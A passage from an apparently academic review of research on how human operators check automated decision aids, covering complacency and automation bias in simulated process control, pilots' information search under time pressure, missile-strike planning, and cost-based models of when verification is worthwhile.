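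(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

where *k* is the number of failures in *n* trials. For missed alarms, this gives 3/12, or 25 percent, for the experience group, and 1/12, or about 8 percent, for the information group. For wrong diagnoses it gives 1/10 for the experience group, which had seen eight correct diagnoses, and 1/12 for the information group, which had seen ten. Nobody supposes that the students did this sum. But it shows that training gave them a strong reason to look around more between alarms, and almost no reason to check diagnoses differently.

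By the time of the false diagnosis, the groups' records were even more alike. The experience group had seen 19 correct diagnoses in a row and the information group 21. Both had also worked through two unreported faults during the test, so they no longer differed much in their experience of missed alarms. The equal number of commission errors is therefore weaker evidence for a specific effect than it appears. The verification scores are better evidence because they come from the first nine faults, when only the experience group had encountered a missed alarm.

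The two kinds of checking also happen at different moments and take different skills, so practice in one is not practice in the other. To catch a missed alarm, an operator has to keep opening readings while nothing seems to be wrong. Catching a false diagnosis requires the operator to delay the repair after an alarm and work out which readings would distinguish the possible faults. The feedback in training may have added to this, since it was based on how many faults the students had detected, which would have encouraged them to search for more. If so, part of the benefit came from the feedback, and experiencing failures alone would not produce it.

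This pattern fits Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance, since a missed alarm is a reason to rely less on the aid's silence and a false diagnosis is a reason to comply less with its recommendations. Researchers who study simple warning systems, which signal only "alarm" or "no alarm", disagree about whether reliance and compliance are independent. The AutoCAMS experiments suggest that people can keep them at least partly separate when using a more complicated aid.

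The data support no claim stronger than "partly". The difference in looking between alarms was so near the significance threshold that, even if the true difference were exactly the size observed, it would be significant in only about half of identical experiments. An equally large effect on the verification scores would also have been missed about half the time. The experiment can therefore rule out a very large spillover from one function to the other, but not a modest one.

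Bahner and colleagues regard the specificity as desirable, and it does have a benefit. An operator who distrusted everything after one missed alarm would waste time checking diagnoses that are nearly always right. But if doubt about one function does not spread to others, operators need more training, with failures of every important function, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. A real aid may have many more functions than an alarm and a diagnosis, and it may fail in ways that nobody has foreseen and no instructor can include in training.

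### Asking operators to be attentive

In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) tested whether instructions could make people pay more attention during a simulated process control task. Some participants received instructions meant to make them feel more engaged in the task and more accountable for it. The participants first dealt with several routine faults using an aid for diagnosing and managing them. Then the aid failed at the same time as a fault occurred, and a second failure followed shortly afterwards.

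The first failure significantly impaired both diagnosis and management, and the instructions made little difference. The small effect of instructions agrees with the AutoCAMS experiments. Every student in Berlin had heard a warning to cross-check AFIRA, but the information group still missed most of the first unreported faults and opened little more than half of the necessary parameters. Describing the aid's limits or appealing to the operator's sense of responsibility seems to help little on its own.

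But the two studies measured different things. Clegg and colleagues looked at how well people coped after the aid failed, and people can cope badly for reasons other than complacency. An operator who has relied on an aid through several faults may be out of practice at diagnosing one alone. More attentive participants might have watched the process more closely during the routine faults and still been no better at finding the next one unaided. Verification scores for the routine faults would help to separate these possibilities.

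In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic and conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment on missed alarms, which Manzey co-authored, unless "prevent" means to eliminate completely. Two of the eleven students who had experienced missed alarms in training still reacted too late to the first one in the test, compared with eight of the ten students without that training.

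## Why operators who check can still accept a wrong diagnosis

A verification score records which readings an operator opened, but not whether the operator understood them. Suppose AFIRA diagnoses a blocked oxygen valve when the real fault is a hole in the cabin wall. An operator who is thinking about the next value to write down may open every reading on the list, miss the strong flow that rules out a blockage, and order the valve repair. The operator would get a perfect verification score despite making a commission error.

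Bahner and colleagues' experiment on missed alarms had only three or four people who checked a wrong diagnosis and still accepted it, too few to study. In two later AutoCAMS experiments, 29 of the 130 students who worked with an aid followed a false diagnosis, and 16 of those 29 had opened all the information they needed to refute it.

### Three versions of the aid

In the first of these experiments, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed and managed every fault by hand. Each of the other three groups used a different version of AFIRA. The simplest version displayed only a diagnosis. The second added a list of steps for the student to carry out. The third carried out the steps itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis.

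The session had five 40-minute blocks, and everyone worked by hand in the first and last. In the middle three, AFIRA diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the 19th. The researchers had told the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

With any of the aids, students diagnosed almost every routine fault correctly, compared with about 91 percent by hand. Students with the third version ordered the right repair after 21 seconds on average, while the other two groups took just over 28. All three versions displayed the same diagnoses, so the third group must have accepted them sooner. This group may have had more reason to hurry, since their aid began to stabilise the cabin only after they confirmed. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated aid waited a fixed time for a veto before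 it acted, so deciding quickly did not make it act sooner. People with that aid spent more time checking than people with a less automated one.

By the standard of necessary parameters, the students in all three groups were hardly complacent. They completed an average of 93.5 percent of the required checks, compared with about 60 percent in the missed-alarm experiment, and this did not decline over the three blocks. The required checks in this experiment included some actions as well as readings, because the most complex faults came in pairs with the same symptoms. To tell such a pair apart, a student had to open two readings, intervene in the system twice and watch what happened. Students completed 97.6 percent of the checks for faults that needed two readings and 91.1 percent for faults that also needed interventions. Most of the shortfall on these complex faults came from the third group,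 whose members usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions.

Over time, students in every group opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. Manzey and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to save effort, and it is close to what Moray meant by eutactic sampling.

Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the false diagnosis: six with the simplest version, seven with the second and five with the third. Of the 14 students who worked by hand, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify. They had more recent practice, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The students with an aid had diagnosed about five faults in six correctly at the first attempt before they received it, and they did no worse when they returned to working by hand at the end.

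Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had checked everything on the list. The scores of students who accepted the diagnosis did not differ significantly from those of students who rejected it. Even if all 24 students who rejected it had checked completely, nearly a third of the complete checks (11 of 35) failed to expose the error.

In the missed-alarm experiment, by contrast, the scores clearly separated the two groups, at 49 and 89 percent. The range of scores probably explains much of the difference between the experiments. When many operators check only half of what they should, a low score identifies many of those who will make an error. When nearly everyone scores above 90 percent, scores can differ only slightly, and most of the remaining errors have another cause.

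Manzey and colleagues looked for that cause by calculating how long each student spent per reading. While AFIRA was right, the students who would later accept the false diagnosis took as long as the others. When AFIRA was wrong, the students who rejected its diagnosis slowed down, while those who accepted it kept their usual pace. The researchers inferred that the students who accepted it had not noticed the contradiction. Someone who notices that a reading does not fit but decides to trust the aid anyway would probably hesitate first.

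This is plausible, but a person could also notice an odd reading and quickly dismiss it. The students who slowed down presumably did so because they had already noticed something, so viewing time is a sign of detection and doesn't help predict who will make an error. Manzey and colleagues accepted that the data were inconclusive, and in the next experiment asked people what they had seen.

### Three routes to a commission error

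In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick suggested that operators may make commission errors because they fail to look for evidence about the aid's advice, or because they have the evidence but discount it. Manzey and colleagues added a third possibility, that operators open the right readings without taking them in. They compare this to inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere.

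The second experiment used the version of AFIRA that carries out the steps itself. Reichenbach and colleagues had admitted the 88 students who took part only after a test in diagnosing faults by hand, so ignorance of the system is unlikely to explain their errors. At the end of the session, AFIRA gave a false diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The student then had to state what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another. The researchers compared these answers with the log of mouse clicks.

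Eleven students had accepted the false diagnosis.

| Route to the error | Opened all necessary readings | Reported the contradiction afterwards | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | no | not needed to classify them | 6 |
| Looking without taking in | yes | no | 4 |
| Discounting | yes | yes | 1 |

Three of the four students who looked at the readings without taking them in said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although he had opened both. The student who discounted the evidence could report all of it but gave no clear reason for following AFIRA. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

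The last comparison suggests that people could ordinarily remember a reading for the short time between the check and the questions. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the 77 had found a contradiction, and a surprising value is easier to remember than an expected one. Asking some students the same questions after a correct diagnosis would have been useful. If many of them had also forgotten their readings, poor recall would not be specific to inattentive checks.

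The three wrong answers about the nitrogen flow also have more than one possible explanation. The students reported a standard flow, which is what they should have seen if AFIRA's diagnosis had been right. They may have paid no attention to the reading and inferred it later from the diagnosis, or they may have looked at a low value and read it as normal because they expected it to be. Manzey and colleagues thought such a confirmation bias unlikely in their first experiment because the readings so plainly contradicted the diagnosis, but these answers make it harder to dismiss. The distinction matters for prevention because an inattentive operator may need fewer distractions, while one who sees what AFIRA has led them to expect might do better to read the values before the diagnosis appears.

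The count for incomplete checking may be too high as well. The researchers put a student in that category for missing any necessary reading, even if a reading the student opened contradicted the diagnosis. A student who opened three of four readings and overlooked a contradiction in the second would count as an incomplete checker, although opening the fourth might have made no difference. The proportions are also rough because there were only 11 people. The experiment is better evidence that the second and third routes exist than of how common they are.

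### One failure and twenty correct diagnoses

The same experiment tested how an aid's record affects operators' checking. Two groups of 22 students saw five correct diagnoses before the false one at the end, and two other groups saw 20. In each pair, one group also saw a false diagnosis at the start. The researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so nobody could guess when the session would end.

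| Students who accepted the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Manzey and colleagues had expected each correct diagnosis to raise an operator's trust, so that the operator would check a little less. When no harm followed, the operator would check less again. They expected a failure to reduce trust and increase checking, with a stronger effect than a correct diagnosis.

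The trust ratings moved roughly as expected. In the long session, trust rose while AFIRA was right and fell sharply after a failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one false one. Students who had met an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for those who had not, and neither group's score changed significantly over the four blocks. So one failure had a lasting effect on checking, but two hours of reliable service did not make students check less. An operator in a real control room may work with a reliable aid for months, and the experiment can't show whether checking would hold up for that long.

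An early failure also reduced commission errors, from nine in 44 students to two in 44. Manzey and colleagues attribute this to better checking, but the table only weakly supports that explanation. They analysed checking over time in the long sessions, where the error counts were almost the same (three and two). Nearly all the benefit came from the short sessions. Perhaps a recent failure makes people read values more attentively, and this effect wears off while the habit of opening them remains. The numbers are too small to tell, but a high checking score late in a long session doesn't necessarily mean that the early failure still protects the operator.

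### Checking after a night without sleep

Tired operators seem likely to become complacent, since accepting a diagnosis is less work than checking it. The Berlin group tested this with 32 engineering students. Half used a version of AFIRA that only displays a diagnosis, and the other half used a version that also carries out the repair steps. Each student did two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the night session first.

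The students worked by hand in the first and last of five blocks and with AFIRA in the middle three, as in the experiment with three versions of the aid. AFIRA gave its only false diagnosis near the end of the second session. By then everyone had the same amount of experience with it, but 16 students encountered the failure during the day and the other 16 at night.

The tired students checked more. At night, students opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent by day, and took 22.7 seconds to decide on a diagnosis, compared with 19.6 seconds by day. Seven of the 16 students who were given the false diagnosis by day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who were given it at night. The version of the aid had no significant effect on any of these measures.

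The researchers suggest that tired people know they are more likely to make mistakes and take more care to compensate. They also consider that opening readings may have helped the students stay awake during long stretches with little to do, in which case the extra checking would not carry over to a busy night shift. The extra care also had drawbacks. The students rated their effort higher at night and responded more slowly in a secondary task, and after a night with the more automated aid, they had more trouble when they had to manage faults by hand again. A designer who weighed these drawbacks against the benefits of checking might conclude that the students were closer to the best rate of checking by day, although seven errors in 16 make that hard to argue.

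In this experiment, the verification score did distinguish the daytime participants who made the error from those who did not. The seven who accepted the false diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5 percent of the readings needed to test it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. The first group had also reduced its checking over the session, while the second had not. With the same simulation, errors came mainly from incomplete checking in this experiment but mainly followed complete checks in another, so the share of commission errors that follow incomplete checking is not fixed.

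The night session combined two burdens, being awake for 20 hours and working before dawn. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tried to separate them by having 49 people use AutoCAMS at five in the morning or five in the afternoon without staying up beforehand. The morning group opened more readings while no alarm was on. It also took more steps to check a false diagnosis from AFIRA than a correct one, which the afternoon group did not. This difference between the groups fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.08).

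The additional checking did not make the early group more accurate. These participants had only a 30 to 40 minute slide presentation about the simulation and then five minutes of practice, while the Berlin students had trained for about four hours. Some participants in the early group may have opened a reading and paid attention to it without knowing what it implied. A verification score would also count this as a good check.

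### Wrong advice and missing advice

If relying on an aid only makes people lose practice or fall behind events, they should struggle however the aid fails. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) tested two kinds of failure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control system. Those with an aid first completed several trials in which its advice was always right. Then, unexpectedly, one group received no advice and another received wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

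Earlier studies of decision aids had also compared missing advice with wrong advice, but their participants had not expected both failures to the same degree. In this study, the failure each group experienced was its first and was unexpected. Missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

Operators who receive wrong advice could ignore it and diagnose the fault unaided, as operators who receive no advice have to. Being out of practice therefore cannot fully explain why they do worse than operators without advice. The wrong advice itself must cause the additional loss. Some operators stop looking once they have an answer, and others may interpret what they see differently because of it.

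Accuracy alone does not show which of the three routes people took, because someone who opened no readings and someone who misread all of them would order the same wrong repair. Wickens and colleagues call the effect of missing advice complacency and the effect of wrong advice automation bias. But if complacency means checking too little, an operator who accepts wrong advice after one glance is also complacent. The labels therefore describe how the aid failed more clearly than what the operator did wrong.

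In the early-morning experiment, Clegg and colleagues scored accuracy as the share of a person's repair orders that were correct. Accuracy averaged 89 percent with a correct diagnosis, 17 percent with a false one and 66 percent with none. Someone who followed the false advice and then got the repair right at the second attempt would have scored 50 percent, so an average of 17 percent means that few people recovered quickly. However, the false diagnosis always came before the missing one, so participants who had to work without advice had more practice and a fresh reason to distrust the aid. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the difference between false advice and none.

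Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid should indicate when its advice is uncertain. A designer could go further and have the aid withhold an uncertain diagnosis, since operators cope better with no diagnosis than with a wrong one, provided they know there is a fault. In the early-morning experiment, a master alarm still turned red when the diagnosis was missing. Withholding the alarm as well would be much less safe. When AFIRA missed a fault entirely in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most of the students without experience of such failures reacted too late.

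### Measuring what operators take in

A verification score measures the first route, the failure to collect the evidence. Researchers need other measures to find out what operators did with the evidence after collecting it.

Viewing time is the easiest measure to add, because the log already contains it. People read at different speeds, so the useful comparison is between an operator's pace on a contradictory reading and that operator's usual pace. In AutoCAMS, however, the interval between two clicks includes thinking as well as looking. An eye tracker could separate the two and would also show whether the operator looked at the value at all.

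A fixation still does not prove that the operator took in the value. Manzey and colleagues mention a flight simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator for the current mode of their flight management system but still made errors about the mode. *Microsaccades Distinguish Looking From Seeing* presents a possible measure of whether people take in what they look at, based on the tiny movements their eyes make while resting on a point. How often operators look is also an uncertain measure of their trust. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, researchers usually interpret more frequent looks at an automated process as a sign of less trust. But in the second Berlin experiment, trust recovered after a failure while checking stayed as high as before.

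Asking operators what they saw comes closest to measuring whether they took it in, but their answers depend on memory. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, had 171 soldiers and civilians monitor security camera footage. According to a questionnaire afterwards, 66 percent had missed a clearly visible event in the area they were attending to. The researchers also had participants describe the scene as they watched. A running description could help distinguish between explanations for the false reports of nitrogen flow. An operator who says "low flow" while looking but later reports a normal flow has forgotten the reading, whereas one who says "normal flow" while looking has misread it. However, talking is an extra task and may make people more attentive than usual.

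Inattentive checks also change the calculation of whether checking is worthwhile. The rule that checking pays when *p* × *L* > *c* assumes that a check always exposes a wrong diagnosis. If it does so only with probability *r*, checking pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

In the earlier example, where a wrong repair leads to ten minutes of trouble, a 20-second check saved an expected 30 seconds. In the first of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, at most 24 of 35 complete checks exposed the false diagnosis, so *r* was no higher than about 0.69. At that value, the expected saving falls to less than 21 seconds, so the 20-second check is barely worth making.

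To estimate *r* for one operator, a researcher has to present false diagnoses and count how many the operator rejects after a complete check. But even one false diagnosis can change how the operator checks later ones. Only the first response measures an operator who has never seen the aid fail, and one response is not enough to estimate a probability. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* much more easily for a group of such operators than for any one of them.

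## Information search by pilots and mission planners under time pressure

Whether a check is worth making depends on how often it exposes an error and on how much the operator gives up to make it, which increases under time pressure. Researchers have studied information search under time pressure in two experiments, one with airline pilots and one with people planning missile strikes. It helps to work out how much a perfectly sensible operator would search before judging whether these people searched too little.

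### When a full check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the aid is wrong, *L* the loss from following it when it is wrong, *n* the number of readings in a full check, and *c* the cost of each reading. A full check is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* > *n* × *c*.

Meteorologists use the same reasoning, which they call the cost-loss model, to decide whether a forecast justifies a precaution. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of bad weather is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents. For an operator, the corresponding threshold is (*n* × *c*) / *L*.

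For simplicity, the formula assumes that only a complete check reveals an error, so an operator who opens three of four readings learns nothing. It also assumes that the operator fully corrects any error the check reveals, without further time or effort.

Suppose an aid is wrong one time in ten (*p* = 0.1), following a wrong diagnosis loses the operator 100 points, and a full check takes four readings, each using time worth 2 points. The check takes 8 points' worth of time and saves an expected 10 points, so the operator should check. If a second alarm then goes off elsewhere and the time for each reading becomes worth 3 points, the check takes 12 points' worth of time and still saves only 10, so the operator should accept the diagnosis and move on.

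An operator who does so has a verification score of zero, which falls short of the norm of necessary parameters but meets the cost norm. An operator who opens all four readings during the second alarm meets the norm of necessary parameters but loses 2 points on average, and so is what Moray called sceptical by the cost norm.

The formula's first assumption is too strict for many real diagnoses. It implies that half a check is never worth doing, because two readings at 3 points each lose 6 points and save nothing. In the blocked oxygen valve example, however, each of the four readings ruled out one rival fault, so each had its own value. The constructed numbers below divide the 10 percent chance of a wrong diagnosis among the four rivals and keep the loss at 100 points.

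| Reading | Rival it rules out | Chance of that rival | Expected saving | Worth opening at 2 points? | Worth opening at 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | Empty tank | 6% | 6 | yes | yes |
| Valve setting | Control fault | 2.5% | 2.5 | yes | no |
| Flow rate | Hole in the cabin wall | 1% | 1 | no | no |
| Oxygen graph | Broken flow meter | 0.5% | 0.5 | no | no |

The best operator here opens two readings when there is plenty of time and one under time pressure, which gives verification scores of 50 and 25 percent. An operator who opens only the oxygen graph also scores 25 percent but wastes the effort. The result also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If overlooking a hole in the cabin wall carried a 400-point penalty, the flow rate would be worth opening with or without time pressure.

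A deadline can have a different effect from a higher price. An operator who has time for only two readings cannot meet the norm of necessary parameters. If only a complete check would reveal an error, the operator should open no readings and use the time elsewhere. If each reading rules out one rival, the operator should open the two most valuable readings.

Sometimes the operator can also finish the check late. If being late loses *D* points, finishing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *n* × *c* + *D*. If each reading deducts 2 points and lateness deducts 5, completing the full check loses 13 points, which is more than the 10 it saves. If a wrong repair lost 200 points, the check would save 20, and the operator would be right to miss the deadline.

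An operator without time to check can also reject the aid's advice. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026) analyses this choice for shoppers when a platform recommends a product. Shoppers who can easily verify the recommendation do so, and those who find verification difficult accept it blindly, provided that blind acceptance is better on average than rejection. In AutoCAMS, rejecting a diagnosis means working out the fault by hand, which takes longer than checking. A pilot who doubts an automated approach can often abandon the landing and try again, which makes rejection much more attractive.

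### Checking as a search with diminishing returns

Many checks have no fixed number of steps. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Lijo, an independent researcher, models a worker who checks a draft written by AI and becomes more likely to find an error the longer he or she looks. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*k*),

where *k* is the average time it takes to find one. The first minutes of checking are therefore the most productive. Let *R* be the time it takes to repair an error once the worker has found it, and measure the loss *L* in minutes too. The best checking time is

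*V* = *k* × ln(*p* / *p*₀), with *p*₀ = *k* / (*L* − *R*).

If the probability of an error is below *p*₀, the worker should not check. In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, and a missed error loses 600 minutes. This makes *p*₀ about 0.85 percent. A worker whose drafts are wrong one time in ten should check each for about 12 minutes.

The model can be extended to time pressure by assuming that each minute of checking now displaces two minutes' worth of other work. This doubles *p*₀ to about 1.7 percent and reduces the best checking time to about nine minutes. The share of drafts with an undetected error also doubles, from 0.85 to 1.7 percent. So even a worker who always makes the best choice will search less and miss more errors under time pressure, and observing both effects is not enough to show complacency.

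An operator who doesn't know *p* can still get some guidance from the formula for *V*. Lijo calculates that a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold but still does some checking loses 6.7 × *k* minutes per task, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses only 1.4 × *k*. With *k* at five minutes, these losses are about 34 and 7 minutes. Overestimating the aid's error rate is therefore safer than underestimating it, though the exact figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors.

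### Working faster, filtering and omitting

*Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions Under Time and System Effectiveness Constraints*, a plan for an experiment with clinicians, repeats Ordonez and Benson's distinction between time constraints and time pressure. A time constraint exists whenever a task has a deadline, but time pressure exists only if the deadline makes the person feel a need to cope with it. An operator who has five minutes for a two-minute check has a time constraint but no time pressure.

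Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, list three common ways of coping with time pressure. People may process information faster (acceleration), concentrate on some of it at the expense of the rest (filtering), or ignore parts of it (omission). When they filter, they usually drop what seems least important first. Earlier research found that people rely less on acceleration alone as the deadline gets tighter, presumably because there is a limit to how fast they can read.

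An operator in AutoCAMS who responds to time pressure only by working faster can still open every necessary parameter and keep a perfect verification score. Nurses in a simulated acute care setting may have coped this way. *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations* reports that a 20-second limit had little effect on the quality of their judgements. The researchers suggest that the limit was mild enough for the nurses to speed up without changing how they reasoned. An earlier study with nurses found a significant decline in judgement quality under time pressure.

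Reading faster makes a check less valuable if it makes people less likely to take in what they open. Suppose the operator facing the second alarm reads faster and so loses 2 points per reading again instead of 3. The whole check again uses 8 points, but it saves only 10 × *r*, where *r* is the probability that a complete check exposes a wrong diagnosis, so it is worth making only if *r* is above 0.8. In the experiment with three versions of AFIRA, *r* was no higher than about 0.69, and those students were not especially hurried.

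Filtering and omission lower the verification score, but they can be good strategies. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, studied how people choose among decision strategies that differ in accuracy and effort. In their simulation, several shortcuts were clearly more accurate than a normative procedure under time constraints, but no shortcut did well in every condition. The likely reason is that a thorough procedure examines the options one at a time, so a person who runs out of time knows a great deal about one option and nothing about the others. In two further experiments that traced how people searched for information, participants largely used the strategies that the simulation had identified as efficient.

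These participants were choosing between options, which is a different task from working with an automated diagnosis. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a shortened search is careless. They also show why "normative" should be used carefully, since the best procedure with unlimited time may be a poor choice for someone with 20 seconds.

People adapt less well when a situation makes conflicting demands. *When time is money* describes two experiments with opportunity-cost time pressure, in which taking longer reduces what a person can gain. This pressure corresponds closely to a rise in *c*, and participants generally adapted to it. But under it, those who were supposed to emphasise accuracy received a lower expected payoff than those who were supposed to save effort. Presumably they took too long over each decision, which would put them closer to scepticism than to complacency.

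### Airline pilots and conflicting indicators

Mosier's standard for pilots is closer to a list of necessary parameters than to a calculation of costs. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) distinguishes correspondence, which is agreement between a judgement and the facts, from coherence, which is consistency among the pieces of information behind it. A pilot who judges height by looking at the runway aims directly at correspondence. A pilot flying through cloud has only the instruments, and can usually judge accurately only by making sure that they are consistent with each other and with the flight. This requires knowing which data are relevant and integrating all of them.

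One of Mosier's examples is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. Investigators believe that the pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The setting "-33" meant that angle in one mode of the flight control unit, but in the mode that was apparently active it meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate until it hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. The number would have looked right to anyone who read it without checking the mode. Under both the cost norm and the coherence standard, pilots should check the mode in this situation, because checking takes a moment and the loss from a mistake is enormous.

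For most diagnoses, a coherent picture takes longer to establish. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007) gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios. Each pilot started with some information from either an automated system or another source, then accessed more to diagnose the problem and decide what to do. In some scenarios, the pieces of information conflicted. The researchers compared pilots who had to reach a diagnosis quickly with pilots under no time pressure, and measured how much information they accessed, how accurate their diagnoses were and how confident they felt.

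Time pressure strongly impaired both the pilots' search for information and the accuracy of their diagnoses. Mosier attributes the lower accuracy to the shorter search, in which pilots tended to miss relevant information. This is plausible, but time pressure could also have made pilots worse at interpreting the information they found. An experimenter could separate the two effects by showing hurried and unhurried pilots the same information and comparing their diagnoses.

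Conflicting information made the effects of time pressure worse, but overall pilots responded to it sensibly. They took longer, accessed more information and double-checked more of it. A conflict is a sign that the first diagnosis may be wrong, so it raises *p*. In the earlier example, an operator who loses 3 points per reading should check only if *p* is above 12 percent. If a contradictory indicator raises *p* to 30 percent, a full check loses 12 points but saves an expected 30, so the operator should make it despite the time pressure.

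The hurried pilots did especially badly when information conflicted. They may have stopped searching while they still had time, which would be hard to justify. But a conflict also raises *n*, because a pilot has to work out which indicator is misleading. Suppose a pilot has time for four readings, and a diagnosis takes four readings when the indicators agree and seven when they conflict. A pilot who reads steadily until the deadline will finish the first search but miss three readings in the second. Time pressure will therefore do more harm when the indicators conflict, even though the pilot is equally diligent in both cases.

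Mosier and colleagues were surprised to find that the source of the initial information had no effect on any of the measures. If trust in automation had made the pilots search less, they should have accessed less information after an automated indication than after one from another source. The shortened search therefore seems to be a general response to time pressure. Automation bias may still be present in cockpits, since pilots who give too much weight to any first indication could follow a wrong automated one.

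The results on confidence are the best evidence in this study that some pilots misjudged how much to search. More confident pilots accessed less information, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Searching less would be reasonable if confidence were a good guide to accuracy, because a pilot who is sure for good reason has a low *p* and little to gain from another reading. An economical search only works if a person can recognise the cases that need more checking, and these pilots could not rely on their confidence to do that.

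Earlier work by Mosier and her colleagues suggests that false memories can give pilots misplaced confidence in their checks. Pilots in a simulation shut down an engine because of an apparent fire and afterwards "remembered" several confirming indicators that had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and attributes it to a tendency to see what one expects. A pilot with such a memory would sincerely report having made a thorough check.

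Mosier and colleagues recommend that airlines train pilots to use coherent diagnostic processes as standard procedure, and that designers build automation to encourage them. Under the cost norm, training pilots always to complete the full search would have both benefits and drawbacks, because some searches aren't worth finishing. A display that reduced the time and effort of each reading, for instance by grouping related values, would help whichever standard the airline preferred. Mosier recognises the difficulty and says that how to ensure enough analysis without overloading the pilot is perhaps the most important open question in the field.

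### Planning missile strikes

The pilots had to decide how much more information to look up. Participants in the experiment by Boussemart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to decide whether to let a computer do part of the work. The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely more on automation to cope with the extra load.

Participants matched missiles on several ships with missions. Each missile needed the right navigation equipment and warhead type for its mission. Within these hard constraints, participants were to cover the most important missions first, choose missiles with a high probability of hitting the target, and prefer ships that were due back in port soon. They could make the matches by hand or ask the computer for a complete set. The computer's solution always met the hard constraints but was usually not the best available, and the researchers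 told participants this during training.

Eighteen people took part, most of them students, and software faults left usable data from 16. Each did two scenarios in random order. In one, they had five minutes to complete a plan, which earlier trials had shown to be comfortable. The other began in the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' order of importance, and participants had a minute and a half to revise their plans. The best performer could win a $60 gift certificate.

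As expected, participants called on the automation more often in the scenario with the new orders. The researchers sorted the number of calls into none, one, and two or more, and found that time pressure doubled the odds of being in a higher category. For example, if 40 percent of people would call on the automation at least once without time pressure, about 57 percent would do so with it. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.16 to 3.42, so the true effect could be anything from a slight increase in the odds to more than a tripling.

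Boussemart and colleagues checked whether one scenario was simply harder by comparing the first three and a half minutes, when both groups of orders were still unchanged. Neither the number of calls nor performance differed significantly, so the additional calls probably came from what happened afterwards. But participants then had both less time and a new problem to solve. Someone who uses the computer once per plan would use it once in the calm scenario and twice in the other, even with an hour for each. A third scenario, with the same change of orders and plenty of time to respond, would show how many of the additional calls came from time pressure.

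The overall quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the scenarios. The researchers suggest that the time pressure may have been too mild to do harm, or that the automation may have offset the effects of the pressure. If the second explanation is right, relying more on the computer was a good decision, and it would be a mistake to call it complacency because the number of calls went up.

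The researchers also looked for changes in strategy by counting three recurring chains of actions, which together made up about 85 percent of what participants did. They found no significant differences. In one chain, participants selected a criterion, called on the automation and evaluated the match it proposed. More calls should have made this chain more common, unless participants had become less likely to evaluate the results, which would be a sign of complacency. The counts do not rule this out, but with only 16 people and few calls each, the analysis could easily have missed an increase in the chain.

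In interviews after the experiment, several participants said that they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused to use it because they didn't know the algorithm and expected to do better by hand. The researchers had the impression that the change of orders affected these people most. The best result in the hurried scenario came from a participant who considered the computer's solution good enough. After the new orders arrived, he asked for a new solution and reassigned two missiles.

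The participants who kept planning by hand may have relied on the aid too little, judged by the cost norm. Suppose a finished hand-made plan would score 5 points more than the computer's, but the person has time to complete only half of it. The computer's imperfect plan is then much better than the half-finished one, so the person should accept it and spend the remaining seconds on the most valuable improvements. These interviews are weak evidence because the right choice is easier to see afterward, but they suggest that time pressure may also stop people from using an aid that would help them.

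### Separating complacency from justified economy

Neither experiment can show whether its participants were complacent or sensibly limiting their checks. The pilots' shorter searches fell short of the coherence standard, but the results do not include the costs of a delay or a wrong diagnosis, which are needed to apply the cost norm. In the strike-planning experiment, the number of calls measures how often participants used the computer, not whether they checked its solutions. The aid also never broke a hard constraint, so *p* was zero for those constraints and checking them had no benefit.

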